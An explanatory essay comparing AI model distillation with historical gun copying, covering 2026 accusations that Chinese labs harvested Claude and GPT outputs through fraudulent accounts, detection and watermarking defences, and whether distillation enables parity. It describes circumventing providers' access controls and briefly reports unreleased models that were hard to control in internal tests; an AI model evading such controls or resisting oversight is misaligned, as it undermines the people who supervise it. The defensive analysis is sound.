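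Guns kept leaving England despite the rules of 1574, some smuggled and others exported under government licence. When the House of Commons debated the trade in 1601, Walter Raleigh said that one English ship could once beat ten Spanish ones, but that exported English guns had made the two sides nearly equal. He wanted tighter controls and was surely exaggerating, but he would have had no reason to make the argument if the existing rules had worked.

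A buyer who wanted to copy an exported iron gun needed suitable ore, a good furnace and a lot of practice to cast a sound one. Sweden had the ore, and in the early seventeenth century it built up a large industry with Dutch money and skilled ironworkers from the Low Countries. Its guns then took much of the foreign market that English founders had supplied. England had kept its lead for decades, probably more because iron guns were hard to cast than because the Privy Council forbade their sale.

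The Privy Council had to watch every harbour and creek in south-east England. An AI company receives every request on its own machines and can record it, which makes enforcement much easier. But the company still has to work out which requests come from someone training a rival model.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee that deals with competition with China. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters report that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. The memo was titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", according to Mahmood's later testimony to the same committee. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) quotes the memo's central allegation, that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs automatically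 and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. OpenAI also warned that copied models often lose their safeguards, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of running a larger campaign from 22 April to 5 June. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report on the letter, notes that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The table lists Anthropic's allegations. An exchange is one prompt and the model's answer.

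| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Abilities they allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning and grading |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 | Coding, tool use, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | Coding and tool use |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |

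Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's requests to that company's published product plans. Such evidence would be much stronger than a resemblance between two models' answers. But Anthropic holds the records, competes with the companies it accuses, and used the same announcement to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, favours action against the campaigns, but its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

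On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) gives its reference number as NSTM-4. Asia Times quotes Kratsios conceding that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He complained that they appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

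The memorandum called for the government and companies to share information and coordinate their defences, and for officials to explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow it to sanction them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander".

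American officials also raised the issue privately. AsiaOne reports that in talks in Chengdu in July, they told Chinese regulators that some of this collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. An American official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitment.

In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) to the three companies Anthropic had named in February. The agencies alleged that the six had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also made the much stronger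 claim that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

Some details suggest that the agencies compiled their lists of distilled models carelessly, though they do not refute the accusation. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models listed include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used it only for later models or later versions of R1 and V3. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

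Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded on 9 September that she had not read the reports, but urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms. That is a fair description of distillation in general, but Anthropic's complaint is about access through fraudulent accounts, which the ministry's statement, as Xinhua reports it, does not mention.

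It is unclear how the American government can punish a distiller. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it through their terms of service, which are hard to enforce against a company in China. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends starting with the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. If that failed, the government would sanction individual engineers and account resellers, and finally the companies themselves. The essay acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

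Such penalties would make distillation riskier for a company that wants American chips or customers. They would not stop anyone from sending prompts to a model, so the AI companies still need their own defences.

### Checking who is asking

A provider can ask customers to prove who they are, refuse service in some countries and limit each account's usage. It can also look for suspicious patterns. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is ordinary, but if hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of slight variations, someone is probably collecting training data.

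The alleged Alibaba campaign shows why a provider has to compare accounts with one another. Dividing 28.8 million exchanges by 25,000 accounts and 45 days gives:

28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

Together the accounts sent about 640,000 requests a day, but a programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send as many as the average account did. That average alone would not identify the accounts, though some were probably active for only part of the campaign and therefore busier during that time.

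The NSA and its partners recommend watching for other signs, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, or subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price. They also want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, because a campaign spread over several services may look small to each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum by early April, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

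Detection has had some success. Anthropic says it discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But the campaign that Anthropic reported in June was larger than the three February campaigns combined, and it began two months after Anthropic said it had strengthened its defences. Better detection may have made more of the copying visible, but the defences still did not prevent someone from obtaining nearly 29 million answers in six weeks. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* dismisses the companies' defences as triage because new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

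Stricter detection would catch more honest customers, because there are so many more of them. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which a thousand belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of the distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags:

- 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 distillers
- 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 honest customers

More than nine in ten of the flagged accounts are honest. To cut that share to about one in ten, the provider would have to wrongly flag no more than one customer in ten thousand. These numbers are invented, but any detector for rare behaviour has this problem.

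Mistakes will affect some legitimate users more than others. A new company that starts using an AI model for all its programming may show several of the signs on the NSA's list. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used these most often, which means extra paperwork for students, researchers and small firms. Toner points out that academics commonly distil the big companies' models for research, and that people largely regard this as legitimate. Their requests could look much like a small illicit campaign.

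### Hiding and changing the answers

A provider that cannot reliably identify distillers can make its answers less useful for training. The simplest way is to hide the reasoning traces, which reduces what a student model learns but does not prevent distillation.

Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning also withholds useful information from honest customers. Someone who asks a model to check a contract or find a bug may want to see which possibilities it considered and why it rejected them. A summary is easier to read but may leave out a doubtful step, and it is of little use to researchers who study how models reason.

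A provider can also change how the model chooses its words. In 2025, Savani, Trockman and colleagues introduced a method called antidistillation sampling, which steers a model towards wording that a student would learn less from. The program gives each possible next token a score:

score = log p / τ + λΔ

Here p is the probability the teacher would normally give the token, and τ is the temperature. Δ estimates how much worse a student would get at some set of problems if it trained on that token, and λ is the weight the program gives this harm. The program then converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way.

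The provider doesn't have the distiller's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It copies the stand-in and shifts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the problems. If the worsened copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, that token would push a student in the same bad direction, so the program gives it a positive Δ. This requires running two extra models for every token, though they can be much smaller than the teacher.

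Suppose the next word could be "so", with a probability of 50%, "hence", with 49.9%, or a wrong word, with 0.1%. If λΔ is −1 for "so" and +1 for the other two, then at a temperature of 1 the probabilities become about 12%, 88% and 0.2%. The customer would hardly notice, because the program has mostly replaced one suitable word with another. But if λΔ for the wrong word were 5, its probability would rise to about 9%, and the model would soon make mistakes.

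Savani and colleagues found this trade-off in experiments on mathematics problems. With moderate steering, students learned considerably less while the teacher's accuracy held up fairly well. Stronger steering harmed the students more but also made the teacher less accurate. The experiments used small models, and it is uncertain how well the method would work on a frontier model or against a student very different from the stand-in.

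A provider can have another program rewrite the model's finished text, which might keep the conclusion but shorten the explanation or leave out intermediate steps. This also makes the text less useful to some customers, because a clear explanation helps a person for much the same reason that it helps a student model. Someone trying to learn mathematics loses most of what they paid for, though a customer who wants only the answer loses little.

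The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. This spares most customers but can harm those whom the detector flags by mistake. They may never find out that they are receiving slightly worse code or less reliable medical explanations, whereas a customer whose account is closed knows about it and can appeal. Anthropic said in February that it was developing changes to its models' outputs that would not harm legitimate customers, but it did not describe them or give any results.

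#### Marking the answers

Watermarking can help to prove that someone trained a model on another model's answers, though it does not make those answers less useful for training. In a common version, a program uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary in half and makes the model slightly more likely to choose tokens from one of the halves. The division changes with each token, so a reader sees nothing unusual. A student model trained on the text picks up some of the same preference.

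An investigator who knows how the program divides the vocabulary can then test the student. A model that had never seen the watermarked text would choose from the favoured half about half the time. In 10,000 tokens, that is 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50. If the student chose 5,200, it would be four standard deviations above the expected number:

z = (5,200 − 5,000) / 50 = 4

A result that high would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues could detect the effect with high confidence even when only 5% of a student's training text carried the watermark, if they had good access to the student.

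A watermark does little harm to honest customers, though it works less well in mathematics and code, where there is often only one right next token. Outsiders now have to take Anthropic's word for its findings, but with a watermark, a court or an independent laboratory could test a suspected student without seeing customer records. A positive result would prove only that the student had trained on watermarked text, not how the company got that text. Many customers publish answers from AI models on the web, where any company may collect them.

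### Keeping the model inside the company

A company can avoid these difficulties by not selling access to its best model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. More than two dozen sources told her that the companies already have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models.

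Their motive is safety, not fear of copying. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. But outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot question, so withholding one for safety would protect it from distillation better than any of the defences above.

Even then, some of the model's work will probably get out. Anthropic and OpenAI have published mathematical proofs produced by unreleased models, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. A rival can train on these proofs, but there are few of them compared with the millions of answers in a distillation campaign, and a finished proof leaves out most of the false starts.

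A greater leak comes from the company's own products. Toner cites Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash models that it sells. If a company did the same with an internal model, outsiders could query the student and indirectly copy some of the teacher's abilities. The company could decide which abilities to pass on and when, so it would have far more control than if it sold access to the original.

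Withholding a model is expensive. AI companies spend billions of dollars on computing and recover the money by selling subscriptions and API access. A company that sells only weaker models may lose customers to its rivals. It can still earn something indirectly from a model it withholds by using it internally, for example in its own research, whereas an army that kept its best gun out of battle to prevent its capture would get no military use from it.

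Customers can also lose a model they already depend on. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could get hold of them. In response, Anthropic disabled access to the models worldwide, which cut off all customers, including honest ones.

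The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* describes an American presidential memorandum that orders agencies to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation. It also forbids companies from disabling or changing an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government approves first.

### When the student becomes a teacher

Once someone else has trained a student model, none of these measures gives the owner control over it. If the student's maker publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and the owner can't close the downloaders' accounts or monitor their requests. Anthropic warns that copied abilities would then spread "beyond any single government's control". The owner would be in the same position as the Portuguese traders, who had no say when people on Tanegashima passed guns and gunmaking on to the rest of Japan.

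An open-weight student can be a more convenient teacher than the closed model it learned from. Anyone who downloads the student pays only for the computers to run it, and can calculate its probabilities for every possible next token, read its full reasoning traces, and use it to score another model's attempts.

Some ability is likely to disappear at each step. DeepSeek's student with 32 billion weights took over 89% of R1's lead over its base model on the AIME mathematics competition, and 74% on the GPQA science questions. If a second student started from the same base and took over the same share of the first student's gains, it would have:

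- 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 79% of R1's lead on AIME
- 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 55% of R1's lead on GPQA

This is only an illustration, because a second student with a better base model or more reinforcement learning could match or overtake the first. Likewise, a copied gun can be as good as the original or better if a better smith makes it.

American companies have learned from Chinese models in this way. In 2025, the chip company Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron models on reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1, as DeepSeek's licence allowed, and published the weights. If DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, as American officials allege, then some of OpenAI's work reached Nvidia through DeepSeek, and Nvidia released it to the public. China's commerce ministry said in its reply to the September accusations that some American firms have disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models.

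Others start from the Chinese weights. In March 2026, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Developers noticed a Kimi label in the API's responses, and a co-founder then confirmed the model's origin. According to Fudan University, Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor started with Kimi's weights rather than its answers, so this was not distillation, but any ability that Moonshot had taken from Claude would have come with the weights.

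The American government has trouble stopping people from using the copied abilities, even in the United States. It can punish DeepSeek or Moonshot for how they got their training data, but American developers have already downloaded these companies' models, built products on them and trained new models on the models' answers. Anthropic can close every fraudulent account it finds, but that doesn't disable the copies developers already have.

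## Whether distillation lowers the barrier further than copying hardware did

Distillers have several advantages that the Tanegashima smiths lacked, so it is tempting to conclude that copying an AI model is easier than copying a gun ever was. The argument runs as follows:

1. A distiller can buy a strong model's answers cheaply and ask for more at any time, whereas a smith had to make do with whatever gun he could get.
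2. A training program turns those answers into a working student, so the distiller needs no expert from the company that made the original. The smiths needed a foreign blacksmith.
3. Anyone can duplicate the finished student at almost no cost, whereas a smith had to forge every barrel.
4. Imitating an AI model is therefore easier than imitating any gun.

The three premises are all at least partly true. The conclusion is more doubtful because it also depends on the assumptions that the distiller needs little besides the teacher model's answers and that the student model ends up as good as the teacher.

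### Cheap answers

An outsider could buy as many tokens as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1 for roughly $60,000, which is very little for an AI company. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open Olmo models, thinks the main benefit is access to the compute that produces the answers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he points out that a Chinese company can get into a banned API far more easily than it can smuggle in and set up tens of thousands of chips. It also pays only for what it uses, while a large cluster requires a big financial commitment. For a company with more money than chips, buying answers is one of the few ways to get more compute.

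In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert estimates that a typical collection of training answers covers around a million prompts, and says that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. The most useful prompts come with environments that the developer can reuse for reinforcement learning. A smith could measure every part of a captured gun without deciding in advance which parts mattered, but a distiller learns almost nothing about subjects they didn't ask about.

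The answers are cheap, but a distiller can't count on getting more, because the provider can close the account or stop selling the model.

### Doing without a foreign expert

In distillation, the training program does the job that required the blacksmith on Tanegashima. It finds weights that work without anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI having to explain anything. But some hardware copiers also managed without a teacher, including the Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 and, by Yi Sun-sin's account, the Koreans who copied captured Japanese guns. Distillation therefore has this advantage over the copying on Tanegashima, but not over hardware copying in general.

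The distiller also needs its own skilled people. Lambert reports that researchers have seen many cases where a certain teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse, and he calls choosing and mixing such answers a research problem. The teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, two projects that publish their training data, have had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers. The best teacher was often a smaller model that nobody would have picked. An engineer can't tell which teacher is best by reading the answers, and has to train students on them and compare the results.

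Much of the other knowledge a distiller needs is public, because researchers publish their methods and companies release base models and training software. This is partly why a distiller can do without an expert from the original company. The Tanegashima smiths had only the traders, the guns and their own craft to learn from.

### Duplicating the student

The premise about duplication is the strongest of the three. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blogger's analysis (scaling01, 2026), reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. If each weight takes one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download it in a little over six hours. Tanegashima needed about a year to make several dozen guns, and any of them might have had a bad breech, whereas all correct copies of the file are identical.

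Running the copy takes a lot of hardware. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, just holding those weights takes 14 chips. Smaller models need less hardware but are also less capable. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the leader on a general index of ability, and the best that runs on a single chip scores 23 points below. An army needs a gun for every gunner. One running copy of a model can serve many people, though each answer uses compute. The main expense is therefore using the model, not copying it.

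Licences add some limits. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that companies selling access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot once they pass a $20 million threshold, and that courts have tested few terms of this kind. Such terms inconvenience large, law-abiding companies but hardly matter to anyone else.

A stolen model, or one that a company trained without a teacher, is just as easy to duplicate as a distilled one. Distillation can produce the first student, which can then be copied like any other software. The first distiller has to overcome the whole barrier, but someone who downloads the student needs only the hardware to run it. Every new gunmaking town, by contrast, needed its own smiths and tools, and Sakai's first expert spent a year or two on Tanegashima learning the trade.

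### The six parts of the barrier

The table divides the barrier to imitation into six parts and compares a matchlock with a language model.

| Part of the barrier | Copying a gun | Distilling a model | Usually easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One sample, which the copier keeps | Cheap answers, until the provider refuses | Distilling |
| Prior skill | Metalworking, and often an expert for the missing steps | Engineers who can prepare data and run training | Depends on the copier |
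| Tools and materials | A forge, iron and saltpetre | A base model and chips | Distilling for one skill, guns for full equality |
| Quality of the copy | Sometimes equal to the original or better | Close in some skills, behind in others | Guns |
| Each further copy | Another barrel, lock and stock | A copied file, plus chips to run it | Distilling |
| Freedom from the original maker | Nearly complete once the smiths know every step | The student keeps working, but improving it takes new answers or new research | Guns |

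A copier who fails at one essential part ends up without a working copy, so counting rows is a poor way to decide which barrier is lower. The Tanegashima smiths could do almost everything required and still had not made a gun. For a distiller, the parts most likely to cause failure are tools, quality and freedom from the maker.

#### Tools and materials

Swordsmiths already had forges, and iron was an ordinary material. A distiller needs a base model and chips. It can often download a base model for free, which makes this part of the barrier look almost as low as it was for the swordsmiths. But the base model limits how much training on another model's answers can achieve, and only a few organisations can train a better one. Moonshot may have used Claude's answers in making Kimi K3, but it still had to train a network almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. A Reuters investigation carried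 by AsiaOne likewise notes that distillation can't eliminate the need for advanced computing power.

#### Quality of the copy

A soldier could judge a copied gun by whether it shot as far, as hard and as reliably as the original. A model has thousands of uses, and a student may equal its teacher in one and be much worse in another. Kimi K3 is a useful example because American officials accuse its maker of distillation on a large scale. According to Mozilla, it went straight to first place in a contest where developers compare website code without knowing which model wrote it. On expert professional work, it was 92 points behind Claude Fable 5 in Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. In chess, that difference means the stronger player should score about 63%:

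1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that K3 performed significantly worse than the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. Other Chinese models also have weaknesses. When Mozilla compared how well models find several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

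Well-known tests probably make such models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz also expects K3 to be less impressive in practical use than on benchmarks.

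Much more than distillation went into these models, so their weaknesses don't measure what distillation leaves out. But even with all their other resources, some of the best-funded companies accused of distillation still haven't made a model that equals the originals in every area.

#### Freedom from the original maker

A student model keeps working after the provider closes the account used to train it. In that sense, the distiller is as independent as Kinbei was after his lessons. But AI models go out of date much faster than matchlocks did, and the distiller then has to choose between querying a newer teacher and doing its own research. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained a Qwen model on answers from o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

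A student model can outperform its teacher, though. Lambert's example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus. He believes Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from versions of Opus. An outsider would find it harder to do the same, because Anthropic had full access to both models and could improve the student in other ways.

An outsider can also switch to a different teacher model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines trained its own base model, Inkling, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage of training. Lambert suspects that open-weight models may be easier to learn from because developers can modify and experiment with them. If so, a distiller depends less on any one company than it appears to, though it still needs somebody to have built a better model first.

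### A small team that wants one skill

How far distillation lowers the barrier depends on what the copier is trying to make. A team of five engineers might want a small model that does one job well. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan did something like this in early 2026. They had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

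Suppose the team needs 5,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each. At the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier, they would cost:

25 million tokens × $15 per million = $375

Such a small number of requests would probably go unnoticed. The team can download a base model and follow a published method, and training might take less than a day on rented chips. If the skill has checkable results, the team can also tell whether the student model has learned it. Even if the first ten attempts fail, the team will spend far more on wages than on answers or chips.

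Distillation is most effective for narrow skills and new fields. Epoch AI estimates that it reduces the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, and expects much bigger savings for a company that cares only about narrow skills. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a developer enters a new field. His example is a set of physics research problems on which American models are far ahead. A developer could collect some similar problems, buy a frontier model's solutions and use them to get its own model started.

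The team is better placed than Tokitaka was in almost every way. He needed a lord's wealth, several smiths, months of failed work and a lucky visit from a blacksmith. The comparison is fair because the arquebus and the team's model each do one job. For this kind of copier, distillation has probably lowered the barrier further than any method of copying guns did, if the base model can already almost do the job.

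### A national laboratory that wants parity

A government that ordered its national laboratory to match the best American models in everything could still afford the answers. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together could have taken 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $2.25 million to $6 million at $15 per million tokens. He thinks this is enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at a comparable stage.

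But the laboratory can't pick only the skills that are easiest to copy, because parity means having no serious weakness. If it had an independent 90% chance of matching each of twenty important abilities, it would have only a 12% chance of matching all twenty. Real abilities are correlated, so the true odds would be better, but the laboratory would still have to find and fix its worst gaps one at a time. It would also need a frontier base model and enough chips for its own reinforcement learning, and distillation would probably not make up for having only a tenth of its rival's compute.

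Distillation also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new methods would need perhaps three months for a new training run. If the laboratory first spent 45 days collecting answers, as long as the campaign Anthropic attributes to operators linked to Alibaba, it would have its student model after about 135 days if nothing went wrong. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5. The laboratory could save some time by collecting and training at once, but at that pace the owner would still replace the original model before the copy was finished.

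The delay may matter more as AI does more of the research. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) argues that American companies used to help their rivals unintentionally, because each better model gave rivals better outputs to train on. Now, he says, the companies are blocking distillation while using their best models to develop the next ones. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR thinks the main cause is probably Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though the estimate is very uncertain. If Qi is right, a follower could keep copying and still fall further behind.

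In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same trend. They argue that a laboratory that distills a strong programming model can use the student model to write training software, produce data and run experiments, and so begin its own cycle of improvement from a better position. Both effects could be real. Copying may give the laboratory a better model for research, but its rival will have a newer one and more compute to run it on.

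A laboratory that wants parity faces a higher barrier than the Tanegashima smiths did. Within about two years, the smiths had guns that did the same job as the originals, and they could make more without the Portuguese. The laboratory couldn't reach that position by buying answers from an API, however many it bought. But an arquebus is a simple machine, and a frontier model is more like the B-29. Distillation's help with the first stages looks more valuable when compared with the effort of copying that aircraft, and it isn't clear which barrier is higher.

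### How much distillation explains about Chinese models

Chinese companies should provide the best evidence of whether distillation makes parity easy, but informed sources disagree about how much it has helped them. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none supported their explanation with a measurement. Washington was also considering penalties, which are easier to justify if distillation is the main cause.

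Lambert is closer to the second view. He doesn't consider distillation crucial to the later training of Chinese models, and he expects DeepSeek's 150,000 alleged exchanges with Claude to have had a negligible effect. A small team may have made them without most of the company knowing. He takes the much larger numbers for Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. In his later essay, he argues that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability. He also says Fable 5 came out too late for Kimi K3 to have been trained on its outputs. This seems right, since only 37 days separated the two, but it doesn't rule out the use of earlier Claude models.

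Beren Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that frontier models' answers give a student an excellent start, but calls them "far from being the primary driver of progress for Chinese labs". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports similar doubts from researchers who saw no evidence for the American claims about K3. Some of them pointed to K3's technical innovations, but a company can do both original engineering and distillation. Mowshowitz judges K3 to be "somewhat distilled".

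Some Chinese models have called themselves Claude. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's text, because a model that learns to predict such text also learns the phrases common in it. A model's use of the name is fairly good evidence that it learned from Claude's outputs, though these could have come from the web. It is very weak evidence of how much ability the model gained from them, since the 2023 imitations of ChatGPT reproduced its style almost perfectly but little of its knowledge.

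Peter Wildeford and Theo Bearman, who want the American government to punish distillers, argue that distillation matters. They say the accused companies carried on because the cost was trivial compared with what they gained. The companies' persistence suggests that they found the answers useful, but it doesn't show that the benefit was large, because even a small benefit would justify so low a cost. Wildeford and Bearman themselves call the amount of ability transferred "unclear and disputed", and say that Chinese companies make genuine advances.

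More interestingly, they argue that distillation may lead Americans to overestimate China. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed in a "missile gap" in which the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, when it actually had far fewer. A Chinese model that owes part of its ability to Claude could similarly make Chinese developers seem better at independent work than they are. If so, the officials who give distillation most of the credit should worry least about a Chinese company overtaking the American ones, since a company that depends on copying will find it hard to get ahead of what it copies.

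### A lag of 93 days

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on sale. He counted from the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score at least as well as K3.1 Pro on an index designed for comparing models over time. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures are less favourable to the Chinese models. In September, Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could complete. Qi reports that K3.1 Pro came twelfth on the newest general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scoring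 47 against 65 for Fable 5.2. It had come fourth on the previous version, which had fewer private tests and put less emphasis on real software engineering and scientific research.

A short lag doesn't show how the follower kept up. As SCSP writes, "Convergence does not establish causation." A test score measures all of a model's ability together, whether it came from a teacher model's answers, a better design, more chips or newly hired researchers. If a company's models gain twenty points in a year, copying might account for fifteen of those points or only five, and the score would be the same.

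Some earlier lags show the difficulty. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model from 2024, was only 71 days behind the closed models when it came out, while DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind. Meta had one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, which is a good explanation for a short lag. Ergo's lag may be longer because Amazon, as an American company, has more to fear from breaking a rival's terms of service and so missed the benefits of distillation. It may also be longer because Moonshot built a better model.

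The timing of the alleged copying doesn't settle the matter either. According to SCSP's approximate figures from Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 tests, the Chinese models were about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind when R1 came out in January 2025, and 9 points behind that November. Yet well over half of the exchanges Anthropic has counted took place in the spring of 2026, so most of the catching up came before the largest known campaign. This counts against the idea that the amount of distillation determines the gap, but it doesn't clear DeepSeek, because OpenAI's accusations concern OpenAI's own models and go back to before R1.

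The lag also depends on which models the leaders choose to sell. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company delays a release for safety reasons, its rivals appear to catch up even if they have done nothing new. The blogger scaling01 thinks this partly explains why K3 looked so close to the frontier in July.

In the same analysis, K3's general ability matched what American models had reached 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But the central estimates were that Chinese companies would take more than eight months to match Claude Mythos Preview, counting from Anthropic's announcement of it in April. The time needed to catch up can be longer than the lag behind earlier models because the leader may have sped up in the meantime.

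scaling01 considers distillation one possible reason for the recent progress of Chinese models, along with several others. Following is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which directions are worth pursuing. The popular tests reward skills that reinforcement learning improves readily. And an observer who looks only at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies is choosing the ones whose gambles paid off.

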